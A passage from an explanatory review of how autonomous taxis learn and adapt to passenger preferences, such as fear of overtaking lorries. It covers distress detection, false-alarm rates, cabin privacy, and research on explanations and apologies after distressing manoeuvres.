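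None of the four style rewards covers overtaking or lorries, so even with all the weight on comfort, the car may still pass the lorry, though gently. A developer could add time beside a lorry as a sixth reward and retrain the network once, after which any passenger could set its weight. But each new reward adds combinations that the network has to learn, and a menu with weights for lorries, tunnels, bridges and tailgaters would soon be too long to use.

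### Weights learned from the passenger's reactions

Mo and colleagues built a controller that sets its weights on speed, acceleration and motion sickness based on how the passenger seems to feel, so the passenger does not have to adjust sliders.

After every eight rides, the software picks informative pairs of rides and assumes that the passenger preferred the one with the higher average emotion score. It then updates its estimate of the weights to better fit those preferences. This assumes that the car can measure emotion continuously, which is a separate problem. The method also needs many rides. Each simulated passenger took 256 rides of up to a minute for each level of susceptibility to motion sickness, or at most just over four hours per level. A commuter might reach that in a couple of weeks, but someone who takes a taxi twice a year would need years.

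Of the three simulated passengers, Alice cares only about speed. Bob likes speed but dislikes acceleration and motion sickness, each in proportion to how much of it he experiences. Zoey also likes speed, but her score collapses once her motion sickness reaches a threshold.

The method worked well for Alice. It put between 86.5% and 98.3% of the weight on speed, and she got faster rides. But when Bob is highly prone to motion sickness, the software puts only 2.7% of the weight on sickness and 42.3% on acceleration, although he minds sickness as much as ever. Acceleration makes passengers sick, so putting weight on either one can spare Bob some nausea, and his choices between rides don't show which of the two bothers him. The weights can produce a suitable ride even when they are wrong about the reason, but an engineer who read them as a description of Bob would conclude that he hardly minds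 feeling sick.

The results for Zoey show a limit of learned weights. In the version where she gets sick easily, her average emotion score fell from 0.746 before learning to −33.250 after it, although the learned weights raised the car's average speed only slightly, from 18.64 to 18.89 metres per second. Her sickness stayed below the threshold of 1 in three of the four test rides. In the other, it peaked at 1.079 and stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds, and her emotion score for that ride averaged −135.207.

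A weighted sum allows a little more sickness in exchange for a little more speed. Zoey accepts that trade over most of the sickness scale, and the car learns from her reactions to go faster. At the threshold she stops accepting it completely, and no weight can represent that. A large enough weight on sickness would keep her below the threshold, but it would also slow down every ride in which she was in no danger of reaching it. She needs a limit on sickness, and Mo and colleagues point out that their learning method doesn't impose one.

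Likewise, for the passenger who panics in the sixth second beside a lorry, the planner should discard any overtake that takes longer than five seconds, however much time it would save, and use the weights only to choose among the rest. The planner would have to be able to break this limit in an emergency. Mo and colleagues' backup routines didn't enforce the car's normal limits on movement, so the car sometimes exceeded them when the planner couldn't find a solution or the safety check overrode it. Its sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 metres per second squared, against a limit of 2.2. Mo and colleagues say they would have to fix this before putting the controller in a real car.

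They also tried leaving terms out. With speed and sickness alone, Zoey never crossed her threshold in 12 test rides, while with all three terms she crossed it once. The full version gave the highest average emotion score in only one of the nine scenarios. This complicates the case for adding missing terms to a cost function. Adding a term the passenger cares about doesn't help if the software can't separate its effect from another term's. Lorries on motorways come with speed, noise and heavy traffic, so the software could easily record a passenger's bad reactions near lorries as a weight on speed.

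The improvement in seven of nine scenarios is also less solid than it sounds, because each result is an average over four test rides. In two of Alice's three scenarios, only one of the four rides improved. Since the passengers are simulated with formulas, this is a test of whether the mathematics works. It worked for simple preferences, but human reactions will be noisier than Alice's.

### Language models that take passenger input

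A passenger could say "please stay behind lorries" instead of using the sliders or spending four hours riding. Turning such a request into driving is difficult because large language models are slow and can give unsafe advice, while a planner has to react at once. *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the work between two systems.

The slow system is a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It receives the passenger's words, a short description of the road and the nearest vehicles, and records of similar past situations. It works through these step by step and chooses a preferred lane. The fast system is a driving network trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for being in the preferred lane and for safety, speed and comfort. It picks one of five actions (slow down, cruise, speed up, move left or move right), and a safety filter blocks the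 dangerous ones.

Their main example is an overtake in a simulation of a two-way road. The car comes up behind a slower vehicle, and the passenger says that they are in a hurry to get to work. Because of this, the language model chooses to overtake. It checks that the oncoming lane is clear and asks for the left lane at one second, and the car has moved over by the third second. At 20 seconds the language model asks to go back, but a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. The driving network, which decides when each move is safe, first speeds the car up to widen the gap and then returns it to its original lane at 23 seconds.

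This is the reverse of the lorry case. The vehicle overtook because the passenger asked it to, while the other systems in the comparison stayed behind the slow vehicle throughout. In principle, a request to stay in lane could prevent an overtake in the same way.

This prevention would be rough, though. According to Xu and colleagues, the language model receives text describing the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their types. If a passenger asked to stay behind lorries, the text wouldn't identify which vehicles were lorries. That is easy to fix, because perception software already classifies vehicles. A lane preference also can't specify how far to drop back, and a passenger who fears lorries may be no happier close behind one than beside it.

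Xu and colleagues ran at least 100 drives in each of three simulated settings. Their system had the highest success rate in all three and the smoothest acceleration, but it left less margin than PPO, a conventional learning system they tested for comparison. On the highway, the minimum time to collision was 8.65 seconds for their system and 31.88 seconds for PPO. They attribute this to PPO following the slowest vehicle, which they count as a fault because the passenger wanted to arrive on time. PPO would have suited the passenger in the taxi better. Tests of whether a car follows its passenger's wishes should include some passengers who want to go slowly.

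Passengers also don't always say what they want. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer it from information that can include the passenger's words, age, trust in automated vehicles, emotions, posture and reason for travelling. The model summarises the passenger's goal, urgency, physical or emotional condition, preference and tolerance for risk. It then gives the planner a destination and one of three styles (Aggressive, Standard or Conservative), and the planner uses both to choose the route and the path.

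The researchers collected questionnaires and interviews from 226 adults about hypothetical rides, and tested the model on 240 of the resulting records. It picked the style that the passenger had confirmed in 85.42% of cases, and the right destination in 81.25%. When the researchers removed the five-heading summary and had the model answer directly, the figures fell to 81.25% and 79.17%. So the summary helps a little, but the car would still choose the wrong style for roughly one passenger in seven.

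The model did much worse with only the passenger's words, averaging 51.25% accuracy over the two outputs. Adding personal details, emotions, behaviour and emergencies raised this to 58.96%, and adding a description of the scenario raised it to 83.34%. In the published examples, however, the scenario is a written summary that often contains the answer, so the increase is weak evidence that context matters more than speech. One summary states that the passenger has severe motion sickness and feels nauseous and dizzy. A car would have to detect this itself, which would presumably lower the accuracy.

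In one example, a mother with a one-month-old baby is on her way to hospital after a family accident. She has an anxiety disorder or panic attacks, doesn't trust automated vehicles, watches the traffic and asks for the gentlest possible ride. The model rates her urgency as high but her tolerance for risk as low, and sets the planner to drive to the hospital in the Conservative style. That seems right, though a simpler system might have sped up because the destination was a hospital.

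But all that detail ends up as one of three driving styles. The mother, the man who fears lorries and the person with a bad back could all get the same Conservative ride. The language model makes it easier to choose a style but doesn't add any new ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both want an aggressive style may disagree about following distance or overtaking.

The driving was simulated in nuPlan, whose recordings contain no passengers, so Luo and colleagues paired each scene with a passenger record by hand. The planner scored 93.02 on one set of scenes when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 84.05 when they reacted to the car. These scores measure how well it drove, and the researchers say they haven't shown whether passengers would find the rides comfortable or safe. In real-world tests, Cui and colleagues validated an onboard system that takes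 spoken instructions, but according to Surmann and colleagues it handles only narrow, predefined scenarios.

### Stating which value comes first, and when to ask

Preferences encoded as weights can always be traded against one another, and a driving-style label doesn't specify the circumstances in which it applies. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose a format that can express priorities, conditions and limits together, called a value-aligned operational design domain. It specifies where and when the car can drive itself, which goals the car may sacrifice for which others in those conditions, and when it must leave the decision to someone else.

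Each domain ranks goals, though it may leave some unranked. It also has conditions for entering it, conditions that must remain true, and conditions for leaving it. The entry and exit conditions specify how confident the car must be before acting on them, and the exit conditions also specify who decides next. The table shows Rakow and colleagues' motorway example beside an invented one for the lorry.

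| Part | Motorway example | Invented lorry version |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Lower emissions, shorter travel time and smooth traffic flow, all unranked | Staying away from lorries ranks above travel time |
| Enter if | The car won't leave the motorway within 60 seconds | The passenger has said that lorries frighten them |
| Must stay true | Normal motorway traffic, no exit within 30 seconds, same destination | The car can follow the lorry at a safe distance |
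| Ask if | The car is 85% confident that the trip will take over 20% longer | The same |
| Hand over if | The car is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds | Dropping back becomes unsafe, so the ordinary planner takes over |

The driver sets the 20% tolerance, which comes to six minutes on a 30-minute trip. The taxi stays behind the lorry without asking if that adds four minutes, but asks if it adds twelve. Unlike the other methods, this rule can apply to lorries but not caravans, differ between a wet night and a dry afternoon, and set a definite limit instead of a penalty per second.

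It also suits a passenger whose priorities change from trip to trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, describes a car that ranks punctuality above saving energy on the way to an important meeting, but not on a leisure trip. Some rankings, such as safety above comfort, could stay fixed everywhere.

Asking the passenger also has difficulties. Rakow and colleagues mostly consider a driver who can take control, while the taxi's passenger can only answer a question. AIhub does list both the passenger and a fleet management system among those who might decide. The car must estimate how late an answer would still be useful and have a fallback ready if none comes. For the lorry, the fallback should surely be to stay behind, since a terrified passenger may be the least able to reply. Asking about every lorry also draws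 attention to each one, which could make the ride worse than one bad overtake. The tolerance helps by limiting the questions to trips where the delay is large.

Someone also has to think of lorries before writing a rule about them. Rakow and colleagues suggest a way to look for overlooked concerns during development. Developers start with cautious assumptions about what people value, model how the car will interact with them, and search the model for situations in which the car acts legally but may still bother someone. They show these situations to the people concerned and revise the model. In their example, cyclists feel intimidated by cars that pass too close. Distance and speed alone don't explain the complaint, but showing cyclists the same situation in different light and on different road surfaces may reveal that splashing water or noise matters too. Anxious passengers shown a simulated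 motorway would probably mention lorries within minutes, so developers could learn of the problem before it distressed passengers on the road. None of the other methods includes a similar step.

Nobody has tested the proposal, in simulation or with passengers. It also leaves open how the car should recognise "normal traffic" and what counts as upholding a value. Rakow and colleagues ask how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned, and suggest patterns as a practical answer, such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance. That might satisfy a passenger who cares about emissions, but it would not help one with a phobia, who would be just as afraid when the car overtook a lorry even if it had stayed behind the previous two.

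## Detecting that a passenger is distressed

Fault-monitoring software compares what a car does with what its specification requires. For example, it checks whether the sensors agree, whether the planned path stays within its limits, and whether the car is following that path. The software finds no fault when the taxi overtakes the lorry, because the overtake meets the specification. Stricter thresholds wouldn't help, since there is no discrepancy to find. The evidence that something is wrong is the passenger's distress, which the company has to detect by asking the passenger or measuring their reactions.

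### Ratings, stop requests and sliders

A rating after the ride is the cheapest method, but it arrives late, doesn't identify the manoeuvre and can hide a bad moment. *Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 74 people answered emails in a simulated Level 3 car that braked late and hard behind a stationary lorry. Thirty-four of them took over, yet the group's average trust in automation rose from 62% before the first drive to 75% after the last. An earlier, smoother approach to the lorry may have contributed to the rise, but a company that saw only the final ratings would have no reason to look for a problem.

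A request to stop the ride comes sooner and at least shows that the passenger wants something to change. But the absence of a request is only weak evidence that the passenger is comfortable. The simulator in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* had a large red emergency button, and none of the 32 participants pressed it or mentioned wanting to, although many reported clear discomfort. A taxi passenger has even more reason to put up with a bad overtake, because stopping the ride means not reaching their destination. A call to support takes longer, but the passenger can explain what was wrong.

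Researchers get more detail from a lever or knob that participants move throughout the ride. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) had 28 people use a lever to rate their discomfort during simulated drives, then repeated the test a year later. The people who reported the most discomfort the first time mostly did so again, with a correlation of 0.71 for a city drive and 0.82 for a drive with close approaches to a lorry.

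Continuous ratings can still be missing or wrong. Seven of the 28 participants never pressed the lever during the first city drive, and four of those seven didn't press it a year later either. They may have been comfortable throughout or may have ignored the lever. In the facial recognition study, one participant apparently turned the knob the wrong way during a run, and two others moved it only at the very end or not at all. Paying passengers would presumably be less diligent than volunteers, so the method suits trials better than daily service.

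### Signals from the body

Bodily signals don't require the passenger to do anything. *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems, 2018) measured several of them. Forty people sat in a simulated car that approached a slower lorry at 100 km/h, began braking only 9 metres behind it and came within 4.2 metres. The researchers compared each signal during the discomfort participants reported with the same signal in the ten seconds before and after.

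| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the ride | Overall opinion | Minutes or more | Politeness; doesn't identify the manoeuvre |
| Stop request or support call | Distress strong enough to act on | Seconds to minutes | Silence is ambiguous |
| Lever or knob | Reported discomfort from moment to moment | Short, but varies between people | Forgotten or reversed controls |
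| Skin conductance | Arousal, through sweat | About 1 to 5 seconds | Heat, nausea, mental effort, loose sensors |
| Heart rate | Arousal or readiness to act | Several seconds | Can fall when researchers expect a rise |
| Posture | Leaning away from a hazard | Little | Depends on where the hazard is |
| Pupils, blinks and gaze | Attention and arousal | Little for pupils and gaze; blinks are infrequent | Changing light, spectacles |
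| Facial expression | Visible muscle movements | Varies between people | Neutral faces, smiles during or after discomfort |

Heart rate fell during the discomfort, although the researchers had expected it to rise. It reached its lowest level about halfway through and stayed there until roughly five seconds after the discomfort ended. The researchers suggest that the heart slows when a person prepares to act, as it does before a golf putt. Software that used a raised heart rate to detect distress would therefore have classified these people as calm.

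Skin conductance, measured with a wristband, showed almost no change. Beggiato and colleagues note that the wrist is much less sensitive than the fingers, and that the readings depended on how tightly people wore the band. The facial recognition study got better results with electrodes on the fingers. A simple classifier used the size and timing of the largest skin response in each ride to distinguish a dynamic driving style from a calm one. It was right 74.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the researchers had to discard six participants' readings, possibly because the electrodes had come loose.

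Participants blinked about once every four seconds before the discomfort and once every six seconds during it. The taxi is beside the lorry for eight seconds, so the difference would be less than one blink. Their pupils widened, but pupils also respond to light, which changes constantly on a real road.

Participants also pushed themselves back in their seats, and a pressure mat detected this without a camera. This movement is a promising sign of distress when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, but a passenger frightened by a lorry alongside may lean sideways or freeze instead.

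### Facial expressions in the 2025 study

A camera might detect distress instead, since people can often see when someone is frightened. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Siemens, tested this in a moving simulator that replayed the movements of a real car as it drove straight, turned right through a wide corner, halted at a stop sign and drove on. The drive had a calm version and a dynamic one, each with and without a pedestrian who crossed at the sign. Participants experienced all four combinations twice and rated their comfort by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable).

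As described earlier, the pedestrian made the ride worse only when the car drove dynamically. The car braked identically whether or not the pedestrian was there, so the researchers concluded that people were reacting to what would happen if the braking failed. Some people said the calm car's timely braking increased their trust. Driving style still mattered more than the pedestrian, according to *Comfort Assessment in Automated Vehicles*, the thesis behind the study.

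The researchers analysed faces only in the dynamic ride with the pedestrian, where a reaction was most likely. Their software labelled each video frame as neutral or as one of six emotions. They excluded eight participants, some for inconsistent ratings and others because the software couldn't read their faces reliably, for reasons that included glasses, looking down and skin tone. A fleet that relied on this software could therefore serve some groups of passengers worse than others.

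Of the remaining 24 people, 15 had neutral faces throughout. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and made up 0.19% of the software's combined scores. The happy expressions typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, perhaps out of relief, so a car that treated smiles as approval would have wrongly recorded its most uncomfortable ride as a success.

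The software is known to recognise fear less reliably than most other emotions, and the camera's position and the eye-tracking glasses hid parts of some faces. But the researchers also watched the recordings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. Most of these people didn't show their discomfort. They knew they were in a simulator, which may have made them less expressive than they would be on a motorway.

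The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the knob ratings from the previous five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 point of a rating in the middle of the scale, a margin that widened to 2 points at the ends.

| Data given to the network | Average error, in points | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
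| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |
| Both, plus time to collision | 1.43 | 60.9% |

Adding skin conductance data to vehicle motion data raised accuracy by about two percentage points but slightly increased the average error. The researchers also tested the network on each of 14 people after training it without that person's data. Its predictions followed their ratings, but motion data alone again worked about as well as both together.

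The study gives good reason to doubt facial emotion recognition, but less support for its claim that skin conductance is a reliable alternative. Every participant felt the same recorded movements, so the network could learn when the unpleasant moments occurred in that drive. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't properly test whether it would work elsewhere. A network that relies on motion also predicts how people typically feel about a manoeuvre. The taxi passes the lorry smoothly, so such a network would probably predict that the passenger is comfortable.

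### Why earlier work found facial changes

Beggiato, Rauh and Krems (2021), in *Multi-camera Face Tracking for Estimating User's Discomfort with Automated Vehicle Operations*, did find that faces change with discomfort. They filmed 81 people during the same kind of close approach to a lorry and tracked 23 small facial movements. Participants pressed and stretched their lips, raised their upper eyelids and inner brows, blinked less and moved their heads back around the moments when they reported discomfort. The researchers interpreted these changes as signs of attention, surprise and tension.

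The two results are compatible. Software that has to choose an emotion may label a face with pressed lips neutral, because pressing the lips is a movement and not one of the six emotions. The 2024 email experiment supports this explanation. Beggiato and colleagues used emotion labels in that experiment and found that only surprise changed noticeably. Even in the most reactive group, surprise peaked on average only 9.7 points above its normal level on a 100-point scale.

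The 2021 results are also averages over 428 video sequences, and averaging can reveal a change too small or too irregular to see in any one face. Beggiato and colleagues write that reliable detection in individuals remains difficult. A company could therefore learn from many faces that a manoeuvre tends to be unpleasant, but still be unable to tell whether it frightened a particular passenger.

Timing may matter too. According to *Understanding the Multidimensional and Dynamic Nature of Facial Expressions*, a fearful expression may build up in stages, with the eyebrows rising before the jaw drops. Software that labels each frame separately ignores that sequence. None of these experiments compared the explanations directly, and the manoeuvres differed, so it isn't clear how much each explanation contributes.

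*Persona-PhysioSync AV* presents a more optimistic view, citing a study in which facial movements and skin conductance together captured people's emotional responses well. Combining signals makes sense when their errors differ. Skin conductance could show that someone is aroused, and the face could show whether the feeling is pleasant. But facial expressions are an unreliable guide to this if people smile when they are uncomfortable, as some did in the 2025 study.

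### How many alarms would be right

If distress is rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly good detector can be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 manoeuvres distress the passenger, and that a detector catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm in 10% of the rest. It would raise 24 correct alarms and 97 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger distressed | 24 | 6 | 30 |
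| Passenger not distressed | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 alarms are correct, or about one in five. The detector's overall accuracy is nearly 90%, which is lower than the 97% it would achieve by never raising an alarm.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the passenger. If someone fears lorries so much that half of all overtakes distress them, the same detector would give 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones in 1,000 overtakes, so 89% would be correct. To reach 89% with ordinary passengers, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.3%, which is much harder than asking passengers whether lorries frighten them.

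In *Detection of Discomfort in Automated Driving via Stochastic Approximation*, Kretzschmar, Pichler and Beggiato (2022) tested a real detector, which performed worse than the hypothetical one. They used pupil size, heart rate, blinks and head position from 20 participants in the lorry experiment. They trained a model on 19 participants and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each participant. On average, it detected 64.3% of the uncomfortable moments, and 27.0% of its alarms were correct.

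Those figures are for individual moments rather than whole manoeuvres, and they come from drives designed to be uncomfortable. The averages imply that participants were uncomfortable roughly 16% of the time and that the detector raised false alarms during about a third of the remaining time. If discomfort occurred only 3% of the time and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 17 would be correct.

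Fitting a model to each person's data didn't solve the problem. Personal models trained on one approach to the lorry and tested on the next detected only 28.0% of the uncomfortable moments. Adding a second approach to the training data raised this to 53.8%, but fewer than a third of the alarms were correct. Kretzschmar and colleagues point out that they had very little data for each person, so personal models could still improve.

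### What a car can safely do with an alarm

If four alarms in five are false, the taxi's response has to be harmless when the alarm is wrong. It also has to allow for delay, because much of the eight seconds beside the lorry may be over by the time skin conductance has risen and the software has processed the signal. Braking to drop back at that point would prolong the time alongside and could surprise the traffic behind. The taxi should finish the overtake normally and should not stop on the hard shoulder.

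After the overtake, the vehicle could leave a longer gap to the next vehicle or accelerate more gently. Staying behind the next lorry is a bigger step. Suppose the 24 distressed passengers have the weight of 1 from the earlier lorry example, and the other 97 have the weight of 0.1. Staying behind would spare the 24 the equivalent of 96 minutes in total, but leave the others worse off by about 310. A company that did this after every alarm would make its passengers worse off overall.

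Offering passengers the choice would inconvenience them much less. After an alarm, the screen could offer to stay behind lorries for the rest of the trip, and passengers who don't mind lorries could ignore it. These offers still need a limit, and one per trip seems enough. At 121 alarms per 1,000 manoeuvres, a trip with 20 manoeuvres would otherwise bring more than two offers on average, most of them prompted by false alarms.

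Beggiato and colleagues (2026) suggest that the car could give more information to passengers who show discomfort, for instance that it has detected a red light and will soon slow down. This is safe even if the car detected discomfort by mistake, as long as the messages don't become a nuisance. Detecting discomfort once is too weak a reason to change how the car drives on later trips.

### The overtake or a phone call?

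An alarm can correctly detect distress but misidentify its cause. If the passenger receives bad news by phone while the taxi passes the lorry, their skin conductance may rise just as it would from fear of the lorry. Timing is of limited help in telling the two apart, because a skin response usually begins one to five seconds after its cause, and on a busy motorway the car has nearly always done something in the previous five seconds. Software that attributed distress to the latest manoeuvre would therefore make this mistake with almost every upsetting phone call.

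Another approach is to count a signal only in situations that could explain it. Beggiato and colleagues (2018) propose counting the push back into the seat only when the car's sensors detect a vehicle close ahead. This would exclude someone who leans back to stretch on an empty road. But the detector would then miss any cause its developers hadn't thought of, and the cost function omitted lorries for the same reason.

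In the email experiment, the researchers counted facial emotions only while participants looked at the road, so that a reaction to an email wouldn't count as a reaction to the car. In a taxi, that filter could exclude the passengers who most need help, because someone terrified of lorries may shut their eyes or stare at their phone when one is near.

Seven participants in that experiment never looked up. Their trust in automation rose from 58% to 89%, the highest final level of any group. They were calm because they hadn't noticed the hard braking, so their calm isn't evidence that they approved of it.

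Repeated reactions are better evidence of the cause. If a passenger reacts to five lorries but to none of the caravans, and was on the phone only once, the lorries are the likely cause. If a passenger rides too rarely to show a pattern, the company can ask what was wrong and include "nothing to do with the ride" among the answers. Asking "Did the lorry frighten you?" would be quicker, but it suggests the answer.

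### Passenger trials before release

In a trial, researchers control the manoeuvre and know when it happens, so they can much more easily link a passenger's distress to it. Volunteers can also hold a lever to report discomfort. The city drive in Beggiato and colleagues' 2026 study had 11 situations that might cause discomfort. Roadworks on a city highway scored worst, followed by approaches to red lights. The average ratings looked very similar a year later, which suggests that developers could use such a list to decide what to fix first.

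Discomfort ratings rose substantially in the second year, when the researchers made the car approach the lorry more closely, cutting the minimum time to collision from 1.84 to 0.84 seconds. Developers could use such ratings to compare two versions of a planner before releasing either.

The choice of volunteers also affects how much distress a trial detects. Participants who trusted automation less at the start tended to report more discomfort, so a trial that attracts enthusiasts will make the car look more comfortable than it is. Small trials can also miss rare fears. If 1.1% of people have a driving phobia at some point in their lives, as Becker and colleagues estimated, a random sample of 28 people has about a 27% chance of including at least one such person.

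A company that wants to know how its cars affect such people has to recruit them deliberately, tell them what the ride involves and let them stop at any time. It should also look at individual results, because one terrified passenger among 28 hardly changes the average.

### What incident databases record

Public databases are unlikely to fill the gap after release. Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records before the researchers removed duplicates. Both collect publicly reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or controversy. These records may over-represent severe outcomes, and they rarely include failures that nobody noticed. Journalists are unlikely to report a smooth overtake that frightened one passenger, because it isn't severe enough and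 nobody else could see that anything was wrong.

The records also lack details that would help to identify a preference failure. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how much the system did on its own, whether a person had a chance to approve the action, or whether anyone could undo it. The absence of preference failures from these databases therefore doesn't show that they are rare. A company would need its own records that link each complaint or alarm to the manoeuvre, the nearby vehicles and whatever the passenger said about the cause.

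### Privacy in the cabin

Those records would contain very personal information. They would include bodily measurements such as heart rate and skin conductance, and a note that someone panics near lorries is close to a diagnosis. An insurer, or an employer who hires drivers, might well want to see the records. A cabin camera also films companions and children, who may never have agreed to be filmed.

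Identifying the cause of a passenger's distress more accurately makes the privacy problem worse. To find out whether a phone call caused the distress, the car has to detect the call, and a microphone that does so may also pick up the conversation. In one case in Wang and colleagues' collection, an Amazon Alexa device in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple learned of it only when the employee told them.

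European law already restricts some ways of detecting distress. The General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. But a notice alone is a weak safeguard in a taxi, because a passenger who reads it after getting in may have no other way home.

A company can reduce the privacy risk by analysing sensor data in the car itself, deleting the raw recordings immediately and keeping only what it needs, such as "prefers to stay behind lorries". It can also make monitoring optional. On present evidence, passengers who refuse a face camera lose little, because the camera is among the most intrusive of these sensors and its emotion labels are among the least informative. They should still be able to tell the company directly that lorries frighten them.

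## Explanation, apology and adaptation after a distressing manoeuvre

When a car brakes for debris that isn't there, engineers have to find the false detection in the logs, then correct and test the software, and every later passenger benefits. The taxi overtook the lorry as specified, so they have nothing to repair, but it has to drive differently the next time it comes up behind a lorry with this passenger inside. An explanation or apology might also help, because the passenger is still on the motorway and still frightened.

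A remedy aimed at the wrong cause leaves the problem in place. If the company responds to phantom braking by recording that the passenger prefers gentle stops, the car will keep braking for debris that isn't there. Treating the overtake as a malfunction will lead engineers to find no fault and close the case, so the car will keep overtaking in a way the passenger dislikes.

### Vague, specific and wrong explanations

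An explanation is the easiest remedy to offer, because the driving can stay the same. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested how detailed explanations should be. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual reality headsets took three simulated city rides of about four minutes each, while a voice announced what the car was doing and why.

On one ride the voice used vague terms, such as "vehicle" for a cyclist and "traffic sign" for a red light. On the other two rides it used specific terms, which exposed the car's mistakes, such as identifying a pedestrian as a cyclist. One of these two rides had 1 wrong explanation out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. The mistakes never affected the driving. Participants rated each ride on a seven-point scale.

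| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Perceived safety and anxiety were almost the same with vague explanations, which hid the mistakes, as with specific explanations that were nearly all correct. The researchers had expected people to feel safer with the vague ones. Frequent mistakes made participants more anxious than they were on either of the other rides. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the one with 12 mistakes, so the rise from 2.79 to 3.31 may be due to chance.

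One participant felt less anxious with the general terms because they were always correct. Others found them too vague, and one wanted to hear about a stop a few metres before it happened. An anxious passenger might likewise want to hear about an overtake before the taxi pulls out.

Wrong explanations can also lower people's opinion of the driving itself. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short videos of simulated rides, including one in which the car crosses the centre line to overtake a slow vehicle. Participants watched each scenario in three versions with identical driving. The explanation was correct, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the reason and what the car was doing. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 with correct explanations, 3.68 with a wrong reason and 2.84 when both were wrong.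 Comfort with relying on the car fell from 4.59 to 3.48 and then to 2.71.

Watching three versions of the same scene probably made the mistakes easier to notice than on a real ride. But a passenger who fears lorries watches them closely and would surely notice if the taxi called one a van. A taxi with a learned planner is more likely to give a wrong reason, because software that produces a plausible explanation afterwards may not identify what led to the overtake.

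Even with correct explanations, participants preferred relying on the car to taking control in only about 37% of their answers. Neither experiment included a ride without explanations, so the results show that bad explanations are worse than good ones, but not that good ones are better than none. In the virtual reality study, the route also changed from ride to ride, which may account for some of the differences.

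### Passengers who understand the overtake and still fear it

An explanation can correct a false belief. In the Japanese overtaking experiment, some participants worried that the system had missed a distant oncoming car, and evidence that it had detected the car might have reassured them. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, tested whether such evidence has that effect.

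In one study, 28 people rode in a simulated car on a rural road, in fog that limited visibility to 50 metres. The car's radar worked through the fog, and the car overtook a slower vehicle four times. Participants could cancel an overtake by pressing the brake. Half of them had a display that showed the road and traffic from above. For half of that group, oncoming cars appeared on the display and then came out of the fog, so participants could check that the display was right. The others with a display met no oncoming traffic, so they could not check it.

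The seven people who could check the display rejected 18% of the overtakes, while the other three groups rejected 68% on average. People who had a display they couldn't check trusted the system less, and felt more in conflict with it, than people who had no display.

Yet the groups reported similar levels of stress. Checking the display apparently made people more willing to let the car overtake but no calmer, although groups of seven are too small to rule out a modest difference in stress. A company that counted only cancelled overtakes would conclude that it had solved the problem, even though passengers might be just as stressed.

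The passenger in the taxi may already accept that the car has detected the lorry and left safe gaps. If so, showing the lorry on a screen would not address their fear, which is of being next to it. An explanation would lower $b$, the weight on seconds beside the lorry in the earlier formula, only if part of that weight came from a mistaken belief about the car. Telling the passenger when the overtake will start and how long it will last might still help, because not knowing what comes next is part of what makes being driven unpleasant. But none of these researchers recruited people who feared lorries, so this is a guess.

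In Woide and colleagues' experiment, average stress fell from 48 out of 100 for the first overtake to 24 for the fourth. That doesn't justify repeatedly overtaking lorries until an anxious passenger gets used to it, because the participants had volunteered for the overtakes and could cancel any of them, whereas the passenger only wanted a ride.

### Apologising and changing priorities

An apology goes further than an explanation if it includes a promise to act differently. In 2023, Harland and colleagues built a software agent that apologises and then changes its own priorities. It repeats three steps:

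1. Act: the agent takes its next action.
2. Assess: it checks whether the user is upset, and whether something it has just done could be the reason.
3. Apologise: it acknowledges that the user is upset, explains what caused this, states what it will avoid in future, and adjusts its priorities to match.

They tested it in a simulated living room, where a robot had to collect rubbish and return home. A table and a cat were in the way, and the robot could finish only by leaving the table out of place or running over the cat's tail. It gained 50 points for finishing, lost 1 for every step, and lost 50 for each kind of harm.

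The robot used multi-objective reinforcement learning to learn several behaviours in advance. Each goal had a threshold, a minimum score the robot tried to reach before improving anything further. A threshold of 0 for the cat meant the robot had to avoid the cat's tail, while −50 meant the tail didn't matter. When the robot apologised for hurting the cat, it raised that threshold to 0 and switched to a behaviour it had already learned.

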